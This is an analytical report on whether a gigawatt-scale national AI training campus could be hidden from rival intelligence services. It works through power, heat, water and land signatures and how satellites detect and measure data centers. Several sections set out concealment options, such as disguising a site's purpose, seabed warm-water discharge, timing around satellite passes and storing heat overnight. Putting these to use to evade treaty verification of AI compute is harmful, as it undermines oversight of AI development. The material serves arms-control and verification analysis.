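# Could a gigawatt-scale national AI project be hidden from rival intelligence services?

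## What a gigawatt AI project is and what hiding it would mean

A gigawatt-scale AI project trains and runs AI models on computers that together draw about a billion watts of electricity, roughly what Seattle uses on average. The companies SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft own the five largest publicly known AI data centers. In a national project, a government would own or direct the work and gather its best chips in one place. It might well want to keep the project secret from foreign intelligence services. Whether it could do so depends on the physical characteristics of the site, which facts about it must stay secret, and who is looking.

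### What the site contains

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that do most of their work on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialized chips. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks these sites, describes the industry's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rack uses more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove such concentrated heat, so most designs run liquid through metal plates on the chips, and large machines outside the building release the heat. Outside there is also a substation, which takes in high-voltage power, and usually a long row of diesel generators for backup.

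Engineers pack the chips closely because the chips have to exchange data constantly. In training, thousands of them each process a share of the data, combine their results, and only then start the next step, so one slow link can delay all the others. This is the main reason developers prefer to put chips on one campus. A single campus also avoids links between distant sites, which can fail during a run, and a company that builds only one needs regulatory approval only once. However, several smaller sites can use spare electricity wherever it is available. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that training at a single site would stay the norm for about two years, though it called this far from clear. A government that can waive its own permits and places a high priority on secrecy might weigh these factors differently from a company.

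An AI data center has little need to be near its users, because a signal crosses from Texas to New York in about 12 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Its location depends mostly on electricity, so a government could build one far from any city if it could bring the power there.

### How to measure it

A data center's size in watts can refer to its IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment uses, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the ratio of facility power to IT power at about 1.3. Epoch AI's newer totals give about the same ratio, with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power across the 99 sites it now covers. The ratio varies by site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as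 Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is site-specific evidence.

The reference site used to assess the evidence is a single campus with a capacity of 1 GW for IT equipment and 1.3 GW for the whole facility. Data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of facility capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so the site would average roughly 0.8 to 1.0 GW.

Sites with the same power can differ in computing capacity because some chips do more computing per watt than others. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI counts 8-bit arithmetic, which most large training runs use, and on that measure an H100 does just under two quadrillion operations a second. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of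 IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which runs on Nvidia chips, has a fifth less power but about a quarter more computing capacity. The reference site would therefore have between about 0.8 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, depending on whose chips it held. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at the density of the Abilene buildings, it would hold nearly half a million chips in about 6,700 racks.

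In Epoch AI's cost model, each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works.

A project on this scale leaves traces. A signature is any trace that an outsider could observe, such as heat, a new power line, a building permit, or a bulk order for chips.

### One real campus, and the largest one

The best example is the campus in Abilene, which Crusoe is building. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* says that land clearing began on 31 May 2024 and that the first building was fully running by about 26 September 2025, sixteen months later. In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates from the pace of the earlier buildings that the last two began running around 1 November 2026, but nobody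 has confirmed that date. If it is right, the whole campus took 29 months.

The site covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers). Epoch AI measures the main buildings at 0.36 square kilometers, and power equipment, cooling equipment and open ground take up the rest of the site. About 3,000 people worked there in July 2025. Most of the electricity comes from the regional grid. The site also has a 350 MW gas plant, which Oracle has described as a backup, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

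The largest AI data center now operating is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW of IT power in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the build from land clearing at the end of February 2025 to a first working cluster that October. Having a large building already on the site helped the company finish this stage in under eight months, which is very fast.

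| | Reference site | Stargate Abilene | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW | 824 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Facility power | 1,300 MW | about 1,180 MW | about 1,600 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 0.8 to 1.2 million | 1.02 million | 1.48 million |
| Capital cost | about $38 billion | $31.2 billion | about $47 billion |
| Land clearing to first computing | | 16 months | under 8 months |

The facility power and cost shown for Colossus 2 are calculated from its IT power using Epoch AI's general ratios. Epoch AI's own last published cost for the site was $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it put IT power at 946 MW.

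Gigawatt sites are large but no longer unique, and they will become more common. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects five campuses above 1.5 GW of IT power by 2028, with Microsoft's Wisconsin campus the largest at about 2.3 GW. This could help a government hide another such site among many, but it also means that many more people are learning what these sites look like.

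### What can be secret

"Hidden" can mean at least five different things, and a government may manage some of them while failing at others.

Secrecy is most complete when a rival does not know that the site exists. Stargate was never meant to be secret in this way. President Trump announced the project just after his inauguration in 2025.

A rival intelligence service could learn from an intercepted message or a talkative official that a project exists without learning where it is. Epoch AI's explainer argues that large data centers are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is big and must be outdoors, and for this reason it calls the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project somewhat inapt. But that judgment is based on commercial sites, whose builders had little reason to conceal them. A site that a state designed for secrecy from the start would be harder to find.

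A project's purpose can be secret even when its buildings are in plain view. WTOP News reports that Abilene's developers first planned the site as a cryptocurrency mine and changed course after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. One of the substations there dates from 2022, two years before anyone cleared ground for the AI buildings. An observer who had recorded the site as a mine would have been right at first and wrong later, even though no one had lied. Deliberately disguising a real site as something else would exploit the same difficulty. A state program could also sit inside a well-known commercial campus with only its purpose concealed. Epoch AI notes that it often cannot tell who uses a given data center, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret, and Colossus 2 alone has three known users.

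Even a known site's size can be hard to establish. In January 2026, The News' *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported that Colossus 2 had crossed the 1 GW mark, while Epoch AI estimated its IT power that month at 239 MW. Epoch AI says its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so ordinary error is unlikely to explain the gap, and so is the difference between IT and facility power. The site's address, owner and purpose were all known, yet public claims about its size still differed by a factor of three or more. For the reference site, an error of a factor of 1.4 either way would leave a rival with a range of about 0.7 to 1.4 GW, and some further doubt about the chips inside.

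The last of the five secrets is how far the work has got, which a government could keep even after losing the other four. At Abilene, satellite images from March 2026 showed Buildings 3 and 4 looking complete. In late April, however, Oracle said that only 200 MW was operational, which matched Buildings 1 and 2 alone, and Epoch AI moved its estimate for the next pair to late May. A finished building does not establish that the chips inside are working, much less what they are computing, whether a training run has succeeded, or how capable the resulting model is.

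### How long it has to last

If the project needs to stay secret only until the chips are running, it must stay hidden throughout construction. At the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, going from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power took, or was projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years. Discovery during construction is worst for the builder, because the site has produced nothing yet and the rival has time to respond.

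A single training run is shorter. Epoch AI estimates that xAI (now SpaceXAI) used about 500 trillion trillion operations to train its model Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would take about a month at the chips' theoretical top speed, and real runs are slower, so the training must have taken longer. The reference site could in principle repeat the job in a few days, but a government that had spent $38 billion would presumably want a much larger model and keep the site busy for months. Once the run is over, the result is a file that can be copied and moved, so exposure of the building matters less.

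Keeping the site secret for years is harder. A government would need to do so if it planned to keep training new models there or to run its models there in large numbers, or if it had signed an agreement that the site violated.

### Who is looking, and why

Open-source analysts work only from public or purchasable material, such as commercial satellite images and permits. Epoch AI is the best-known group to have applied these methods to AI data centers. These analysts are limited partly by their dependence on images from outside providers. Epoch AI says free low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, while high-resolution ones come only sporadically. By late July 2026, it listed five high-resolution images for the whole history of the Abilene campus.

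Companies know about other parts of a project. A chip maker knows who ordered what, a utility knows who asked for a gigawatt, and a building contractor knows what it built. They have no duty to look for secret projects, and they have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about their customers. But their own governments can ask or compel them to share what they know.

Intelligence services can use everything the public can, plus their state's own satellites, sensors and signal interception, which arms-control treaties call "national technical means." The sharpest images that commercial vendors usually sell show details about 30 centimeters across. When President Trump published a photograph of an Iranian launch site in 2019, outside experts judged its resolution to be about 10 centimeters or better. A state can also point its satellites at a suspicious place repeatedly, break into suppliers'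 networks, and recruit people who work on the project. The United States and China have these abilities in quantity, but most countries do not, and even a large service has to divide its attention among many targets. What open-source analysts achieve is a reasonable minimum for what a well-equipped rival could do, at least where the rival cares enough to try.

A government would need to hide different things depending on why it wants secrecy. To protect a lead, it mainly needs to hide its progress, and perhaps the size of the site, so that rivals do not speed up to match it. To prevent sabotage, whether by hacking or physical attack, it mainly needs to hide the location. To evade an agreement, such as a future treaty limiting how much computing anyone may use for training, it may only need to misdescribe the site or understate its size, even if the building is in plain view.

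A rival may look for a secret gigawatt project to learn how quickly it must build its own, to have a target in case of conflict, or to check that the other side is keeping its agreements. It also benefits from knowing when no such project exists, because a government that wrongly believes its adversary has a secret gigawatt site may start building one of its own.

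## Power, heat, water and land: the engineering calculation

At full load the reference site uses 1.3 GW of electricity. Running at that level for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 1.3 × 8,760 = 11,388 gigawatt-hours, or about 11.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). Nearly all of that energy leaves as heat because chips, unlike a smelter, make no product that carries energy away. The power that drives pumps and fans also ends up as heat, and the light in outgoing fiber-optic cables carries off a negligible amount. A builder can choose where the heat goes and what carries it, but the total stays the same.

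### How firm the inputs are

The site would use at most 11.4 TWh a year. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which Epoch AI gives as typical, it would use 6.8 to 9.1 TWh. A government rushing to finish one training run might come closer to the maximum. The cables, pipes and cooling machines still have to be sized for full load, because they must handle the busiest hour.

The ratio of 1.3 between facility power and IT power is less certain. It implies 300 MW of overhead on top of what the computers use. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, a guide from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80 percent of this overhead and electrical losses take most of the rest. Cooling alone would then take 180 to 240 MW, much of it for chillers, which are refrigeration machines that cool water further than outside air can.

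A site that never needs chillers draws much less power. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) modeled liquid-cooled data centers in the weather of 57 cities. They found that facility power could fall to 1.07 or 1.08 times IT power if the electrical equipment was also very efficient. This is a modeled yearly average, while the reference site's 1.3 is a ratio at peak load, so the comparison is rough. Applied directly, the 1.08 ratio would cut the reference site's intake to about 1.08 GW, or 17 percent less.

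The computers themselves still draw 1 GW. Based on Epoch AI's ratios for Nvidia's Blackwell systems, GPUs use about 570 MW of that, and processors, memory, networking and other equipment use the rest. A reasonable range for the whole site is 1.07 to 1.4 GW, and every flow calculated from 1.3 GW scales in proportion to the site's actual power draw.

### Heat and land

Spread over one square kilometer, 1.3 GW is 1,300 watts per square meter, compared with about 1,000 from noon sunlight under a clear sky. The Abilene campus is less concentrated, at roughly 340 watts per square meter (about 1,180 MW on 3.5 square kilometers), but a data center also gives off heat at night, when there is no sunlight.

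Most of the site's 1.3 GW of heat would go into moving air rather than the ground. Imaging satellites would mainly detect warm solid surfaces, because the air blows away and radiates very little in the infrared bands they use. Suppose that 0.2 square kilometers of cooling equipment ran 10 degrees Celsius warmer than the ground around it on a 25-degree night. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so each square meter would emit about 63 watts more than its surroundings. The whole area would emit about 13 MW more, or 1 percent of the site's heat, so a thermal image would show the warm equipment but miss nearly all the heat.

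The computers need little room. A rack has a footprint of about half a square meter, according to Epoch AI, so the reference site's 6,700 racks would stand on about 3,400 square meters, half a soccer field. The main buildings, scaled up from Abilene, would cover about 0.44 square kilometers, 130 times as much. Aisles, pipes and power equipment fill some of that space. A builder who wanted a smaller footprint could stack floors and pack the equipment far more tightly, but the site would still draw the same power and give off the same heat.

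### Getting the heat out

The machines outside the building pass the heat to a "heat sink" (Masanet 2026, *Estimating data center water use*), usually the outdoor air, though it can be a river or the sea. The choice of sink largely determines what an observer could notice.

**Evaporation.** Evaporating a kilogram of warm water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation removed all 1.3 billion watts of heat, the site would lose 1.3 billion ÷ 2.4 million, or about 540 kilograms of water a second, which is 47,000 tonnes a day. Delivering that much would take more than 1,500 tanker trucks a day, so the site would need a river, a large well field or a major water main. On cold days some of the vapor would condense into white plumes.

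Real cooling towers can use more or less water than this simple calculation suggests. Zhang and colleagues calculate yearly averages from 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, depending on climate and water temperature. For the reference site, whose computers would use 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, that means roughly 9,000 to 63,000 tonnes of water a day. In cool climates, much of the heat leaves as warm air. The top of the range exceeds the simple calculation because, in hot, dry climates, evaporation also has to offset the heat of the incoming air and any heat added by chillers.

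Figures from actual projects mostly fall in the lower half of the range. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, gives the example of a 150 MW data center that uses 0.36 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, which scales to about 8,600 tonnes a day at 1 GW. Meta's campus in Indiana will need 30,300 tonnes a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), even though it has "closed-loop" liquid cooling. In such a system, the liquid near the chips circulates in sealed pipes, but as Masanet points out, the machines outside may still evaporate water.

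Yearly totals of water use also don't show how large the supply pipes must be. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found that American data centers often use six times as much water on their peak day as on an average day, and some use more than ten times as much. They describe a project in Indiana, apparently the one that will serve Meta's campus, to expand the district's water and wastewater systems over about six years for more than $1 billion. A rival could notice construction on that scale without finding the data center.

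A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 10 degrees, removing 1.3 GW by dry cooling takes about 108,000 cubic meters of air a second, enough to fill a cube 48 meters on each side. At an air speed of 5 meters a second, the openings would have to total 21,600 square meters, about three soccer fields. A 20-degree rise would halve both the airflow and the area of the openings.

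Evaporative towers need far less fan area. Epoch AI estimates that seven towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two 5.5-meter fans, provide about 210 MW of cooling, which closely matches a permit document. The reference site would need about 43 such towers, with roughly 2,000 square meters of fan openings in total.

Dry cooling needs more air but uses almost no water. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) gives a first fill of one million gallons for each of the eight buildings, and maintenance use of about 50,000 gallons per building a year. For the whole campus, that is 30,000 tonnes once and about four tonnes a day afterward. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) gives a larger fill and smaller top-ups for a campus in New Mexico. These are the companies' own forecasts for places where water use is contentious, but even a tenfold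 error would not matter here.

Dry cooling has traditionally used more electricity than evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues quote a claim that evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand at a new Louisiana campus by 25 to 35 percent in summer. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives the same percentages for cooling power alone, which is easier to believe, since cooling is a minor part of the total. Running the cooling water warmer reduces the extra electricity needed for dry cooling. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with water entering the racks at 49 °C, outside air alone could provide the cooling for at least 99.5 percent of the year in every climate zone. At 45 °C, which Nvidia's newest Rubin chips can accept, it could do so on 77 percent of the world's land. Hotter chips waste more power, so warmer water is not always the cheapest design, but a government with $38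 billion to spend could do without a large water supply almost anywhere.

The project might also do without the rows of outdoor cooling units that make most AI data centers recognizable. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more than 1 GW of IT power and, according to Epoch AI, no external cooling infrastructure. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing division, says its data centers in that county cool mainly with outside air, using no cooling water from October to March and using it for only a few hours on an average day in the other months. The air still has to pass through the buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A government could use less dense racks and more floor space if it accepted slower communication between chips.

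**Rivers and the sea.** A cubic meter of water absorbs about 4.2 million joules per degree Celsius, some 3,500 times as much as the same volume of air. Removing 1.3 GW of heat while warming the water by 10 degrees takes 31 cubic meters a second, roughly half the average flow of the Thames at London. Limiting the rise to 3 degrees would take about 100 cubic meters a second, which only a large river, a big lake or the sea could supply. Nearly all of the water returns to its source, and the site needs no cooling towers or large fans.

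Power stations routinely use this kind of cooling. The reference site would draw about 86 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat. According to figures Masanet collects, thermal power stations withdraw from almost nothing to more than 200 liters for each kilowatt-hour they generate. He notes that a few data centers already use surface water, including some that float or sit on the seabed. The visible traces are an intake, an outfall and a patch of warm water. Discharging through many openings along the seabed would dilute the warm water before it reached the surface. In the United States the Clean Water Act restricts hot discharges, but a government that wanted secrecy could presumably exempt itself.

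### Getting the power in

A 1.3 GW site that draws its power from the grid will connect to the high-voltage network. The power in a three-phase line is 1.73 × voltage × current, so at 345,000 volts, a common level for long American lines, 1.3 GW means about 2,200 amperes in each phase. At 138,000 volts it means about 5,400 amperes, which would take several lines. An operator that could not tolerate a single failure would want at least two connections. Overhead lines need towers tens of meters tall along a cleared strip of land, and a substation where they end.

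Much of this can be moved out of sight, with some drawbacks. Undersea cables already carry similar loads, such as the 1.4 GW North Sea Link between Norway and Britain. Buried cables can do the same on land, though the trench is conspicuous while it is open. Epoch AI observes that substations in China often sit inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing. Building the campus beside an existing power station would almost eliminate the new line. However, 1.3 GW is about the whole output of a large nuclear reactor, and the station's former customers would have to get their electricity elsewhere.

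An on-site gas plant that turns 50 percent of its fuel energy into electricity would burn gas at a rate of 2.6 GW, or 225 trillion joules a day. At about 36 million joules per cubic meter, the site would need some 6 million cubic meters of gas a day. Simple turbines are less efficient, and at 38 percent the site would need about 8 million.

The gas pipeline would be easier to conceal than the exhaust. At 70 times atmospheric pressure and a speed of 10 meters a second, the gas would fit in a buried pipe less than half a meter wide. The plant would emit about 12,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, and its waste heat would double the site's total heat output to 2.6 GW. Some of that heat would leave through stacks, and exhaust from simple turbines, at several hundred degrees, is a much stronger infrared source than lukewarm cooling air. Crusoe says catalytic converters on Abilene's turbines turn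 nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water vapor, but they don't reduce the heat or carbon dioxide.

Fuel cells generate electricity without a flame, and Oracle's *Project Jupiter water facts* (2026) says they will supply all the power for the New Mexico campus. Cells of this type usually run on natural gas, so they would still need a pipeline and give off carbon dioxide and heat, but their exhaust would be cooler than that of a plant that burns gas.

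Time is also a constraint. Bye reports in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that new transmission lines in the United States typically take around ten years. A 3.6 GW gas plant in Florida took five years from permit to completion. She attributes much of the delay to permits, which a determined government could override, so these figures reflect American procedure more than engineering limits.

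Solar panels have no exhaust and need no fuel. Ten hours of battery storage would be affordable, at about $1.5 billion using Bye's price of $115 per kilowatt-hour. But panels produce on average perhaps a quarter of their rated output, so the site would need about 5.2 GW of them. At roughly two hectares per megawatt, they would cover about 100 square kilometers, which is too much land for a secret site.

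Backup generators are the easiest part of the power system to leave out. One of the Project Rainier data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic has plans for 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI. Abilene's gas plant could power less than a third of the campus. Companies buy backup because idle chips are expensive. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a secret site could omit most of the generators and lose some time in a power cut.

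### The same load in other industries

A gigawatt is a lot of power for one site, but heavy industry has operated on this scale for decades. The sizes below assume typical figures of about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminum, 20 billion joules per tonne of steel made from ore, and 40 percent efficiency for a coal-fired power station.

| | Energy intake | Heat given off | Bulk freight |
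|---|---|---|---|
| Reference site on the grid | 1.3 GW, electric | 1.3 GW, lukewarm | almost none once complete |
| Aluminum smelter, 0.8 million tonnes a year | 1.3 GW, electric | roughly half the intake | about 4,400 tonnes of alumina a day |
| Steelworks, 2 million tonnes a year | 1.3 GW, mostly coal | roughly two-thirds of the intake, much of it very hot | about 12,000 tonnes of ore and coal a day |
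| Coal power station, 870 MW of output | 2.2 GW, coal | 1.3 GW, mostly lukewarm | about 8,000 tonnes of coal a day |

Steelworks that melt scrap with electricity are a poor match for this level of power use. They need only about half a megawatt-hour per tonne, so 11.4 TWh would be enough for over 20 million tonnes a year, more than any single works can melt.

The reference site's power use and heat output would not be unusual. The largest smelters, which make well over a million tonnes of metal a year, draw more electricity than it would, and many power stations give off more heat. A data center stands out because it uses as much electricity as a smelter but has no trains, ships or stockpiles, so anyone passing it off as a factory would have to supply the freight as well.

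### What money and design can change

However much the builder spends, the site's power intake and heat output can't fall much below 1.07 GW while the computers run at full load. Large amounts of electricity or fuel must therefore enter the site continuously, and large amounts of warm air, vapor or warm water must leave it. The builder can choose among these and combine them, for example by cooling with air for most of the year and with water only in heat waves. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if towers use water only above 30 °C, the median yearly consumption falls by 98 percent. The water supply would still have to meet demand on the hottest day.

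A builder might also store heat at night, when infrared contrast is usually strongest, and release it during the day. Twelve hours of heat at 1.3 GW is 15.6 gigawatt-hours. About 670,000 cubic meters of water could hold that by warming 20 degrees, which would take a basin 10 meters deep and 260 meters on each side. A state could build this, but the cooling system would then have to remove 2.6 GW by day, with twice the air or water.

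More efficient chips use less power, give off less heat and need less cooling water per unit of computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, computing capacity equal to a million H100s would need nearly 1.3 GW of IT power with New Carlisle's chips and about 0.8 GW with Abilene's. A country with access only to less efficient chips would have to hide a bigger power supply and more heat for the same amount of computing.

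## Tests of whether satellites can find and measure data centers

Satellite images could help a rival find an unknown site, measure a known one, or identify what a site is for. Most published work measures data centers whose addresses were already public, or follows their construction. There is much less evidence on finding unknown sites, and images are least useful for identifying a site's purpose.

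### What the sensors record

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they cannot work at night or through cloud. The detail they show depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free, have 10-meter pixels. At that size, the Abilene campus would fill about 35,000 pixels, but a single chiller would cover less than one. In the sharpest commercial images, a 5.5-meter cooling tower fan is about 18 pixels wide. The fans on air-cooled chillers are usually less than a meter across, or about three pixels, which makes them hard to count.

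Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. Payload, a space industry news outlet, reports that most orbiting thermal sensors have a resolution of 100 meters or coarser. At 100 meters, the 0.2 square kilometers of cooling equipment assumed earlier for the reference site would fill 20 pixels. HotSat-2, a satellite owned by the British company SatVu, has 3.5-meter pixels, so the same equipment would fill about 16,000 of them. SatNews (2026) reports that HotSat-2 began commercial service in June 2026, works by day and night, and can film for up to 60 seconds.

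HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared (roughly 3 to 5 micrometers), which suits mildly warm targets. A surface at 35 °C gives off about 14 percent more total radiation than one at 25 °C, but nearly 50 percent more at 4 micrometers. Night images are easier to interpret because reflected sunlight interferes at these wavelengths. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* listings give HotSat-2 an orbit that crosses the equator at noon. It therefore passes over most places near midday or midnight, and a builder who knew this could plan around those times.

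A thermal satellite camera records the temperature of a building's outer surfaces. Infrared from inside does not pass through an ordinary roof or wall, so an analyst has to infer what is inside. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) therefore overstates what such a camera does. The newspaper also reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites, whose images it shares only with its closest intelligence allies.

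Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Building in a cloudy region to block optical satellites would therefore do little against radar. Steel frames and substations return strong echoes because they are full of metal corners. However, the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists radar only as a subject for future research, along with thermal imaging.

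| Sensor | What it records | Pixel size | How often it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | sunlight | 10 m | every 3 to 5 days |
| Commercial optical | sunlight | about 30 cm | on request |
| Landsat thermal, free | heat | 100 m | every 8 days |
| HotSat-2 | heat | 3.5 m | on request, one satellite |
| Sentinel-1 radar, free | microwave echoes | about 20 m | every 6 to 12 days |
| Commercial radar | microwave echoes | about 25 cm | on request |

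SatVu plans to have ten or more satellites within the next two to three years, which it says would allow up to 20 observations a day of important targets. With one satellite, it can observe them far less often.

### From cleared land to turning fans

FAS divides the construction of a large data center into eight stages: site clearing, layout of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 images, which are free and frequent, for land clearing and roofs, and buys sharper images to study the cooling equipment. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, has automated part of this work. CPR (2026) presented open code that combines Sentinel-2 images from a 30-day window to avoid cloud and exports pictures of a data center from two periods, but the user has to supply the location.

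The FAS study is the most detailed public account of analyzing these images by eye. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, examined a 100 MW data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. Both sites were already publicly known, and Ajman is a tenth the size of the reference site.

In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the Ajman project, an image showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. A rival could have seen that someone was building there, but not what. After the announcement, images could be used to check the company's claims. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the site's outline and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations,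 and the metal framing was still nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The company first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

A secret project would make no announcements to check, but analysts could still date each stage from the same images. They might also be able to estimate capacity, because, as FAS points out, the foundations can show where the rows of racks will stand. At Ajman the foundations were visible for months before the roof went on. FAS did not try this estimate at either site, so its accuracy is unknown.

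FAS judges optical satellite images better for tracking a data center's construction than its operation, because little changes outside once the building is finished, and parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Spinning cooling fans are stronger evidence of operation. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes colored motion artifacts on many of the fans at Meta's campus in Utah. Satellite cameras often record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves a colored fringe. Epoch AI took these fringes, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that Buildings 1 and 2, with 133 MW of IT power, were running.

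Turning fans show that the cooling system is on, but not how hard the computers are working. Crews also run the fans while testing a new building, and some fans may stand still on a cold day at a busy site. A single image is therefore weaker evidence than the same pattern repeated over months.

Thermal images could help show whether a data center that looks finished is operating. SynMax, a company that sells satellite-based data on energy projects, used them to check a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone pictures from March 2026 showed the rooftop cooling equipment fully installed, so the building would have looked ready in an optical image. But in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax concluded from thermal images that it was not operating. SynMax was assessing its own product, and some of the images came from a drone, which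 a rival could not easily fly over a guarded site.

### Turning fans into megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, on the principle that a data center has to remove about as much heat as it uses electricity. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas to them. The capacity of an air-cooled chiller, for example, rises with its number of fans. Other inputs include the diameter of the fans and the floor space the unit occupies. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, estimates the capacity of one unit, counts the units, and calculates:

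IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility power to IT power

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. If an analyst counted 40 cooling towers like those at Google's Omaha building, at about 30 MW each, their total cooling capacity would be about 1,200 MW. Dividing that by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives 1,000 MW of IT power, and multiplying the IT power by a peak ratio of 1.3 gives 1,300 MW of facility power.

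Based on product specifications, Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. That range would put the reference site's IT power anywhere from 500 MW to 2 GW. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it had only a reference value, such as an estimate based on chip numbers, and the model's figures were 77 to 118 percent of that value.

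These checks are not fully independent. Epoch AI says that the largest error was originally higher and that it then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. The 77 to 118 percent range therefore describes how well the model fits data used to tune it. The two near-perfect results are encouraging but too few to establish an error rate. The broader estimate given earlier, within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time, is a more cautious guide.

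The worst known mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, but later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. The error was probably so large because a square meter of fan on an evaporative tower can remove roughly ten times as much heat as one on a dry cooler, based on the engineering figures in the previous section. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

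Epoch AI's close-ups of the Omaha towers and the Abilene chillers came from Vexcel, a company that photographs the ground from aircraft. No company would be selling such pictures of a secret site in a closed country. A rival's own satellites might provide similar detail, given the sharpness of the photograph that President Trump released in 2019, but analysts who depend on commercial satellites would find small fans harder to count.

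In the FAS study's second case, Colossus, much of the information came from public documents. The analyst could see three substations, and the local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW, on an annotated satellite image. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which was broadly consistent with the utility's later statements. Without the annotation, the image would have shown only that two of the substations were similar in size. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

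Epoch AI also used documents to estimate Abilene's power. It compared six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. The sources gave 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. If a government published nothing, a rival would have fewer figures to compare and therefore a wider range of estimates.

All of these methods measure installed capacity. FAS notes that images do not show how fast a cooling tower's fans are turning, so they cannot show how much power a site is using at a given moment. Epoch AI's cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard design, so it cannot estimate the capacity of a campus like New Carlisle.

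### SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine

Thermal images could in principle show which parts of a site are running. In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company says that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, "making clear which parts of the facility are active and which remain dormant," and that the image shows activity in near real time.

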